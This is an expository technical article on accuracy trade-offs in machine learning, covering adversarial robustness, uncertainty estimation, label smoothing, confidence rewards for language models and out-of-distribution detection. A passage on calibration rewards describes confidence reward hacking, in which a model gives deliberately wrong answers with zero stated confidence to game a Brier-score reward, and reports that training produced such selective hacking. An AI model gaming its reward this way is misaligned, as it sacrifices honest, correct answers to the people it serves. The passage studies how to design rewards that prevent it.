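Raghunathan and colleagues show that protection can lower accuracy even when a perfect robust model exists, because the training set is too small. A linear model with three inputs illustrates their explanation. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2, and the single training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and answer 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, which is 0, 0 and 2. If we add an example with inputs (1, 1, 0) and its correct answer, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second input has a variance of 10 and the first a variance of 1, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75.

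The added example was correct, and the true weights fit all the data perfectly. The harm comes from how training selects among the weights that fit the data. Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training examples, which can do the same kind of harm.

Unlabelled data can help because they show which inputs vary most. Raghunathan and colleagues study robust self-training, which

1. trains an ordinary model on the labelled data;
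2. uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs;
3. trains a robust model on both sets.

The third step keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. In the small example, of all the weights that fit both training examples, 0.91, 0.09 and 2 give the predictions closest to the ordinary model's, and they reduce the error to 0.09. For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes answers without noise, unlimited unlabelled data and changes that never alter the right answer.

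They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, plus unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, plus unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 4.5 points, but they also helped ordinary training. When both methods used the images, the gap in clean accuracy between them fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

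Some protection does not lower accuracy on clean images. When the attacker could only shift images slightly or rotate them by up to 30 degrees, training on the worst of ten such changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Photographs often show objects tilted or off-centre, so learning to handle such changes probably helps on clean images too.

The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images, so it was flexible enough to be robust but did not generalise well. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise describes the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

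Experiments seem to conflict on how adversarial training's effect on clean accuracy changes with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when they were many. These findings could both be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, under a weak attacker, the loss first grows with more data and then falls to zero. Under a strong attacker, whose changes can alter the true answer, the loss never disappears. The shrinking loss on CIFAR-10 fits the weak-attacker case, but it doesn't show that the loss would reach zero.

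### One weight for the balance

A method called TRADES lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The adversarially trained network in the table above has a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

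TRADES has a separate term for each kind of error:

loss(prediction for x, label) + β · max over δ in Δ of loss(prediction for x + δ, prediction for x)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the changed input, which pushes the decision boundary away from the examples. This second term doesn't use labels, so it also works on unlabelled data.

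Zhang, Xing and their co-authors show the effect of the weight β with an extreme example. They divide a line into strips as wide as the allowed change, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. With a weight near zero, training finds a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack. With a very large weight, training finds a classifier that gives every input the same label and is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. But in this example the attacker changes an input's true label by moving it into the next strip, so a robust classifier must mislabel some inputs. Changes too small for a person to notice should rarely change the true label of a photograph.

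Yang and colleagues measured the weight's effect on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031, and on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.005.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
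| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, almost all of the loss in clean accuracy occurs at the smallest weight, so a developer who accepts any protection of this kind might as well choose a larger weight. On Restricted ImageNet, the smallest weight lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 72 points. Increasing the weight to 6 lowers clean accuracy by another 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by only about 2 more.

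The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the network. On MNIST with β = 6, a small network lost 1.7 points, while a larger one lost nothing and was 98.7% accurate under attack. Adding dropout, a form of regularisation, to TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, still 2.6 points higher. These results support the view of Yang and colleagues that much of the loss comes from current training methods.

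### What a protected network gives up

Protecting against larger changes lowers accuracy more. Sanyal and colleagues trained the same type of network against attackers with different limits on the size of their changes, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. The dataset is probably CIFAR-10, though they do not name it beside the results.

| Limit in training | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on training images |
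|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.0 on changes to a CIFAR-10 image allows every value to change by between four and five brightness steps. Protecting against changes within that limit lowers accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for a limit of 0.25.

The gap between training and test accuracy stays between 4 and 5 points in all three rows, so the network does worse on new images because it no longer fits the training images, not because it generalises less well. The networks of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, fitted almost all their clean training images but lost 16 points on the test set. The two studies used different networks and attackers, so a shortage of data may explain the loss in Yang and colleagues' networks, while a failure to fit the training examples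 may explain it here.

Some of the examples that a protected network fails to fit are mislabelled. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, or about 9,000. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network still memorised most of the randomly labelled images.

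On CIFAR-10 the missed examples were often unusual images rather than errors. Training images that the robust network missed and the ordinary one got right had higher memorisation scores, by Feldman and Zhang's measure, than their class as a whole. Sanyal and colleagues also found several pairs of closely similar training and test images where the robust network missed both and the ordinary network got both right. This is consistent with Feldman's argument for memorising unusual examples. But Sanyal and colleagues picked the pairs by hand, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from failing to memorise unusual images.

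Protection against one kind of change can also reduce tolerance of another. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports a test of four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, the paper also reports that adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in the test set.

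### Has the gap closed?

Published estimates of robustness are often too high, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. The RobustBench benchmark therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a group of attacks, some of which use the network's internal details and others only its answers. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, AutoAttack lowered almost all earlier estimates. TRADES, for example, reached about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original tests but has 53.1% on the leaderboard. The benchmark excludes models that use randomness, so randomised smoothing does not appear in the ranking.

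The next table shows progress on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. The 2018 figures come from an earlier edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% | 94.8 points |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43.1 points |
| Most robust in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 25.2 points |
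| Most robust in April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 points |

The loss of clean accuracy has fallen from 7.6 points to 1.1, but the second figure understates the loss because the two networks compared differ in size and training data. The ordinary network is much smaller than the leading robust one and was trained without the 300 million synthetic images used for the robust one. With 500,000 unlabelled images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy to 96.4%, which is 2.7 points above that of the leading robust network.

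Some systems on the list lose no clean accuracy by this comparison. One that combines two networks has 95.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network, and 69.7% robust accuracy, four points below the leader. When the square root of the sum of squared changes is limited to 0.5, the best model on the list of Croce and colleagues has 95.5% clean and 85.0% robust accuracy.

Generated images account for much of the progress. The leaderboard contains several models with the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, but different training data.

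| Training data besides CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Additional real images (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Generated images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Images from a better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first generated images added as much robustness as real ones but less clean accuracy, and images from a better generator improved on both results. Training methods also improved over the same years, so the data may not account for all of the gain. Larger networks also do better. In the 2023 study, a smaller network reached 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy.

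In April 2026 the three highest entries on RobustBench still dated from 2024. The second scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack designed for it reduced this to 73.1%, so the ranking needs more than one test. The lack of newer leaders does not prove that scale and generated data have reached their limit, because fewer researchers may be submitting models. But the leaderboard shows no sign that either had closed the remaining gap by then, even on small photographs in ten classes.

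## Does teaching a model to express uncertainty cost accuracy?

A model can learn to express uncertainty without losing accuracy, but some common training methods do reduce it. A network trained to predict the size of its own errors can make larger errors as a result. Training on softened labels can raise a classifier's accuracy while making its confidence a less reliable guide to which answers are right. Language models trained to decline questions make fewer mistakes, but they also decline many questions they would have answered correctly.

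### Noise and lack of data

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Outcomes may vary even when the inputs are the same, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have too few examples to learn from, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that waits at a clinic have a variance of 100 around an unknown mean, and we predict the next wait from the average of n earlier ones. The expected squared error is

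100 + 100/n

With 4 earlier waits, it is 125, of which 25 comes from having little data. With 400, it is 100.25. More records of the same kind can't bring it below 100, although a new input such as the time of arrival might.

During training, a model should tolerate large errors in regions where the data is noisy, but it may be worth learning from them in regions with few examples.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

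An ordinary regression network predicts one number for each input. A second output can predict the variance of the answer around that number, so that the network reports more uncertainty for some inputs than for others. The usual loss is

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where μ is the predicted mean, σ² the predicted variance and y the recorded answer. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the density that a normal distribution with this mean and variance gives to y. A higher variance shrinks the second term but raises the first, so it lowers the loss only where errors are large.

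The pull of an example on the predicted mean is

(y − μ)/σ²

A residual of 2 therefore pulls with a strength of 2 when the variance is 1, and 0.5 when it is 4.

Dividing by the variance makes sense when the variance reflects real noise. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with 100. The plain average of one reading from each has a variance of 25.25. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.99.

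### When a high variance replaces a better fit

The network has no independent measure of the noise, so it learns the variance from its own errors. For an error of size r, the loss is lowest when the variance is r². The pull on the mean is then r/r², or 1/r, which gives the worst-fitted examples the weakest pull. Under squared error, a residual of 10 pulls a hundred times as hard as a residual of 0.1. Under the Gaussian loss with fitted variances, it pulls a hundred times less. (Huber's loss only puts a ceiling on the pull.)

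A network trained with this loss can stop improving because raising the variance reduces the benefit of a better prediction. For a residual of 10, raising the variance from 1 to 100 lowers the loss from 50 to 2.8, even though the prediction is no better. Reducing the residual from 10 to 9 lowers the loss by 9.5 when the variance is 1, but by only 0.1 when it is 100.

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer and colleagues (2022) showed that the Gaussian loss can reduce accuracy even when the data contain almost no noise. They trained networks on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates. Both losses have the same ideal solution,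 so the difference came from how training progressed. Points in the badly fitted region had so little weight that training in effect sampled each one once in 100,000 draws instead of once in 1,000.

In another test, the networks predicted how an object would move after a push. The Gaussian loss led the network to treat some examples as noise, assigning them high variance and largely ignoring them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important ones to predict correctly, because they recorded non-trivial physical interactions.

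### Weakening the effect of the variance

Seitzer and colleagues propose a loss called beta-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood). It multiplies each example's Gaussian loss by σ^(2β), which training treats as a fixed weight. The pull on the mean becomes

(y − μ)/σ^(2 − 2β)

Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 pulls the mean as strongly as squared error does. With a residual of 2 and a variance of 4, the pull is 0.5 at β = 0, 1 at β = 0.5 and 2 at β = 1.

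The table shows test error for some of their tasks, as a percentage of the error of a network trained on squared error alone. The percentages are calculated from the reported root mean squared errors.

| Task | Gaussian loss | Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | Beta-NLL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 123% | 113% | 112% |
| Energy needs of buildings | 245% | 122% | 167% |
| Drag on yachts | 156% | 301% | 267% |
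| Sliding object | 282% | 94% | 109% |
| Robot arm moving an object | 158% | 93% | 99% |
| Depth in photographs | 102% | 100% | 102% |

The Gaussian loss gave larger errors than squared error on all six tasks. Beta-NLL with β = 0.5 removed most or all of the difference on four, but made the yacht predictions worse, and the results on that task varied widely. It gave smaller errors than squared error on the two tasks with moving objects, though only the gain for the robot arm clearly exceeded the variation between runs.

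On each of 12 standard regression datasets, including the first three in the table, squared error was the most accurate method or statistically tied for first. Beta-NLL with β = 0.5 achieved this on seven datasets and the Gaussian loss on five. Learning a variance therefore reduced accuracy on some datasets, even with the correction.

### Faithful regression

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, argue that having a network predict a variance as well as a mean should never make the mean less accurate. To test this, they remove the parts of the network used only for the variance and train the rest on squared error. They call the full network faithful if its mean predictions are at least as accurate as the reduced network's.

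Their method makes two changes to the Gaussian loss:

1. It multiplies the gradient for the mean by the variance, which cancels the division.
2. It stops the gradient for the variance from changing any layers that the two outputs share.

Every update to the mean is then the same as under squared error, so the predictions are the same too. Beta-NLL with β = 1 makes the first change but not the second, so learning the variance can still affect the shared layers.

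Stirn and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets. They scaled the answers to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Dataset | Mean only | Gaussian loss | Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | Beta-NLL, β = 1 | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval propulsion | 0.025 | 0.533 | 0.159 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Boston house prices | 0.304 | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
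| Superconductors | 0.326 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.326 |
| Red wine quality | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.769 |

Among the methods that predict a variance, the faithful method had the best or joint-best accuracy on all 11 datasets. The Gaussian loss did so on one dataset, and beta-NLL did so on seven with β = 0.5 and six with β = 1. The faithful method also had the best or joint-best calibration on eight datasets, although this comparison excluded any model whose mean predictions were significantly worse than those of the mean-only network.

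The guarantee also means that a faithful network can never predict the mean better than the mean-only network, even when information about the noise would help. Stirn and colleagues found some cases where it did help, in data on how well a gene-silencing tool works. On one of these datasets, beta-NLL with β = 0.5 had an error of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for both the faithful and the mean-only networks.

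In a more recent comparison, no method was consistently the most accurate. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, predicted how evenly chemicals are spread among airborne particles, adding training examples over 20 rounds. When they chose the examples at random, models trained with the Gaussian loss explained 73.0% of the variation in the answers, compared with 72.8% for beta-NLL with β = 0.5 and 71.5% for the faithful method. When they chose the examples on which several networks' predictions differed most, the figures were 72.1%, 74.0% and 74.1%, respectively. These are the best results from any round, and the methods differ by at most two points under either way of choosing examples, so the results are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

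Jiang and colleagues suggest that the faithful method can be too strict, because the shared layers learn nothing about where the data are noisy. Their loss lets the variance influence those layers with a weight of 0.1. The model trained with it explained 73.1% of the variation with random examples and 73.7% with examples that caused disagreement, which is no clear improvement either.

### Ensembles and evidential networks

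The predicted variance is meant to capture noise, not lack of data. An ensemble of several networks, each with a different random starting point, can estimate both. Suppose three networks predict means of 8, 10 and 12 for the same input, with variances of 3, 4 and 5. The average variance, 4, estimates the noise. The variance of the three means, 2.67, estimates the uncertainty due to lack of data, because networks tend to agree where the data largely determine the answer. The total variance is the sum of the two, 6.67.

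Averaging the predictions doesn't lower accuracy, at least as measured by squared error. If the right answer in this example is 11, the three networks have squared errors of 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67. The average prediction is 10, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 2.67 is the variance of the three means, and the difference equals the variance for any set of predictions. By this measure, an ensemble therefore always does at least as well as its members do on average.

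Ensembles need more computing, since each network must be trained separately and run on every new input. They also have any faults that their members share. Stirn and colleagues doubt that averaging can fix the poor fits caused by the Gaussian loss, and report substantial gains from applying their method to ensembles.

Evidential networks try to estimate lack of data with a single network. To classify an image as cat or dog, such a network might output an amount of evidence for each class. Amounts of 2 and 2 give each class a probability of 50%, as do 200 and 200, but the larger amounts indicate more confidence in that estimate.

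Researchers dispute whether these amounts measure lack of knowledge. The training labels show how outcomes vary, but not how much evidence the network should report. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that evidential networks have done well in tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, but that these tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. A network whose uncertainty was ten times too high everywhere would do just as well.

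*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reviews this critique and two others. It credits one of them, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, with starting the theoretical study of these methods, but says that errors in that paper's proofs invalidate some of its main arguments. Those errors don't show that evidential networks work, though. For now it is safer to use the networks' output to rank inputs than to treat it as a measure of how much the model doesn't know.

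### Label smoothing

Classifiers already give a probability for each class, but they are often overconfident because ordinary training pushes the probability of the recorded class towards 1. Label smoothing sets a lower target. With K classes and a smoothing strength of α, the targets are

1 − α + α/K for the recorded class, and α/K for each of the others

With ten classes and α = 0.1, they are 91% and 1%.

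Label smoothing often improves accuracy, and it is so common in ImageNet training that papers sometimes don't mention it. But it can make a classifier worse at selective classification, in which the model may decline to answer when it is unsure. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the strength of smoothing. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks classified every image. When the networks could decline images but had to keep the error rate on the rest to 1%, those trained with smoothing could classify almost none.

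The same happened with street scenes, where the networks labelled each pixel. An ordinary network and a smoothed one both labelled part of a sidewalk as road. The ordinary network assigned much lower confidence to that label, so a system that checks confidence would have had a better chance of catching its mistake.

In a harder test, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. The networks had learned only from photographs. The table shows each network's error rate on the 10% of all images it was most confident about. The last column combines the other two.

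| Smoothing strength α | Photographs | Sketches | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

Stronger smoothing also increased the number of sketches in the most confident tenth, from 1,148 without smoothing to 2,362 at α = 0.3. Smoothing improved overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen a smoothed network.

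Smoothing did not raise accuracy on every dataset. Accuracy did not improve on CIFAR-100 and changed little on two sets of customer records, but selective classification still got worse on all three.

### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

According to Xia and colleagues, smoothing changes the ranking of answers because networks fit some examples better than others. A network that fitted all the targets perfectly would rank its answers as before, since smoothing lowers the highest target probability for every input without changing the order of these probabilities.

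A classifier computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In training, the pull on each score is the target minus the current probability. If the network's preferred class is the recorded one, smoothing lowers its target and so pushes its score down by α(1 − 1/K). If the preferred class is wrong, smoothing raises its target and pushes its score up by α/K. For a prediction with a probability e of being wrong, the average downward push is

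α(1 − e) − α/K

Suppose there are 1,000 classes and α is 0.1. Two predictions have the same confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 50%. Smoothing lowers the score of the more reliable prediction by about 0.095 and that of the less reliable one by about 0.05, so the less reliable prediction can end up with the higher confidence.

The argument is about the training data, but Xia and colleagues also found the predicted pattern on new images. Among predictions with the same stated confidence, networks trained with smoothing tended to have higher top scores when they were wrong than when they were right. In networks trained without smoothing, the top scores were about the same in both cases.

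This pattern makes a repair possible without retraining. Logit normalisation replaces the usual confidence with the top score divided by the overall size of the scores v₁ to v_K:

confidence = max v / (Σ |vₖ|^p)^(1/p)

The usual confidence depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 5 and 3. With p = 2, the normalised confidence is 0.95 for the first pair and 0.86 for the second. Normalisation therefore lowers the confidence of predictions with unusually high top scores, and in a smoothed network these predictions are more often wrong.

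In tests by Xia and colleagues, normalisation greatly improved selective classification for smoothed networks and brought several of them close to ordinary ones. It does not change the predicted classes, so smoothed networks keep any gain in accuracy. Unlike the order-preserving adjustments that repair calibration, it can change how answers are ranked by confidence. It needs labelled validation data to choose p, and it hardly helped networks trained without smoothing.

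Hanselle and colleagues describe another way to soften labels, called label relaxation. The loss is zero as long as the network gives all classes except the recorded one a total probability of α or less. With α = 0.1, the network can give the recorded class any probability from 90% to 100% without a penalty, whereas label smoothing penalises it for going above its target.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

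Language models can decline a question in words, but the usual scoring doesn't reward this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and declining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that common training objectives reward guessing in this way.

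A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − λ(1 − q)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. For a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a target p, the penalty must be p/(1 − p), which is 3 points for a target of 75%. With that penalty, answering scores an average of 0.2 points when the chance of being right is 80% and −0.6 when it is 60%, so the model should decline in the second case.

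### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can answer every question and state its confidence instead of declining some. The Brier score, a standard way to score a stated confidence c, deducts (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The expected deduction is smallest when c equals the true chance q of being right, and it is then q(1 − q).

The Brier score on its own can reward wrong answers. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence loses 0.24 points on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence, it loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

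Damani and colleagues had already proposed adding a point for a right answer as a remedy. If an answer has probability q of being right, the best expected reward is then q − q(1 − q), or q². This rises with q, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is now 0.36 points, while a deliberate mistake still earns nothing.

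The remedy fails if the reward gives calibration too much weight. If the Brier deduction is three times as large, the expected reward is q − 3q(1 − q), which is negative for any q below two thirds, so a deliberate mistake on such questions gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues prove that the weight on the deduction must not exceed 1. They also report that training on practical datasets led to selective hacking only under rewards that allow it.

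They also prove that rewards for confidence are closely related to penalties for wrong answers. A model could take a series of quizzes with different confidence targets, answering only when its stated confidence exceeds the target. A suitably weighted average of its scores over all targets gives a reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. The reward of Damani and colleagues is such an average, with a weight of 2(1 − p) on target p.

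These proofs show what the reward encourages, but not that training will find the best behaviour. Tan and colleagues note that a model with limited capacity may have to trade accuracy against calibration.

### Letting the user set the target

Wrong answers matter more to some users than to others, so a single penalty for them will not suit everyone. Wu and colleagues therefore put a target p in the prompt during training and set the penalty to match, but the trained model behaved almost the same whatever the target.

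*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the same step that cancelled the corrections for noisy rewards. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, and in those groups the division removes any effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose a model declines a question twice and answers it wrongly six times. Without the division, a penalty of 1 gives declining an advantage of 0.75 and answering an advantage of −0.25. A penalty of 9 raises these to 6.75 and −2.25 in size, so large penalties can dominate training and make it unstable. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiply all rewards by (1 − p)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile, but by the end of training no penalty exceeds 1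 point.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 questions and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough breakdown of all the questions.

| Outcome | Target of 10% | Target of 90% |
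|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 10% |
| Declined | 19% | 49% |

With the higher target, the model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones per 100 questions. That trade is worthwhile if a mistake does serious harm, but not if the user can easily check the answers. A user who wants more answers can set a lower target. He et al. report that the training largely preserved the general abilities of a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

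The model still fell short of the highest target, reaching 81% accuracy instead of 90%. At that target a wrong answer loses 9 points, so its answers averaged about −0.9 points, and it would have scored better by declining every question. The penalty calculation assumes that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right, but at high targets this model's estimates were apparently too high.

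## Does preparing for unfamiliar data harm performance on familiar data?

Training a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs often lowers its accuracy on familiar ones by less than a percentage point. Accuracy can drop more on familiar objects in new conditions, because a model trained to be less confident about strange images may also be less confident about a dog in fog. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, can cause a similar drop. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning may recover some of the lost accuracy.

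### Refusing an input or classifying it

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives two photographs unlike its training images, one of a dog in thick fog and one of a bicycle. It should still label the foggy photograph "dog", which requires OOD generalisation. It should refuse to label the bicycle, because neither "cat" nor "dog" would be correct, and this requires OOD detection.

A system that refuses everything unlike its training images will refuse the dog too. In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues point out that tolerating changes and detecting them also conflict in network design. Developers choose networks and training images so that changes such as a shift in an object's position don't alter the prediction. The better this works, the harder it is to tell from the prediction whether anything has changed.

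Detection methods usually give each input a familiarity score and reject inputs that score below a threshold. To compare methods, researchers often set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

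At that threshold the system refuses one familiar input in 20, however good the detector is. The usual accuracy figures don't reflect these refusals because they are based on the classifier's answers to all familiar inputs, including those the system would refuse.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure prepares a classifier for unfamiliar inputs by including some in its training. The developer collects images that belong to none of the known classes and trains the network to give all the known classes equal probabilities on them. The loss is

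L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar examples + λ · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

where ℓ is cross-entropy, x′ is an outlier, u is a target of 1/K for each of the K classes, and λ sets the weight of the outliers.

As with label smoothing, the push on each class's score is the target minus the probability pₖ that the network gives to that class. For an outlier, this push is weighted by λ and equals

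λ · (1/K − pₖ)

which is negative for classes with more than an equal share of the probability and positive for those with less. Once all the probabilities are equal, the outlier has no effect.

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.5, and the network gives an outlier a probability of 91% for "dog" and 1% for each other class. Training on the outlier pushes the score for "dog" down by 0.405 and each other score up by 0.045. Training on a real dog with the same probabilities pushes the score for "dog" up by only 0.09. If the outlier and the real dog share features, training may weaken the link between those features and the label "dog". This would matter more for photographs of dogs in fog than for clear ones, because fog leaves fewer other features to identify the dog.

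### The loss on changed images

Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, using λ = 0.5 and outliers from TIN-597, an image collection that shares no classes with CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy on two other collections of photographs of the same kinds of objects, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by over 10%. It improved detection of new classes in most test collections, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training.

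Tests on unchanged images may miss most of this loss of accuracy. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network with the same outliers, and its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. Li and colleagues report a significant loss on ordinary images too, so the size of that loss may differ between the two experiments. The loss on changed images was measured on a single small network with one value of the weight λ. A smaller weight would probably reduce both the loss and the gain in detection.

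### Does uncertainty show that an input is unfamiliar?

Many detection methods use a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input, while others measure how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of method tests whether the input comes from a different source. Low confidence shows that the input does not clearly fit one of the known labels over the others, and a large distance shows that its features are unusual.

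A network can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label may be right. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A network can also assign high confidence to an unfamiliar image. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. In a larger test, Li and colleagues ran 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet on three collections of unfamiliar images. An image was accepted as familiar if its highest class probability passed a threshold, which was set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images.

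Feature distance fails to identify unfamiliar data when training didn't require the network to learn how that data differs from familiar data. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance method separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

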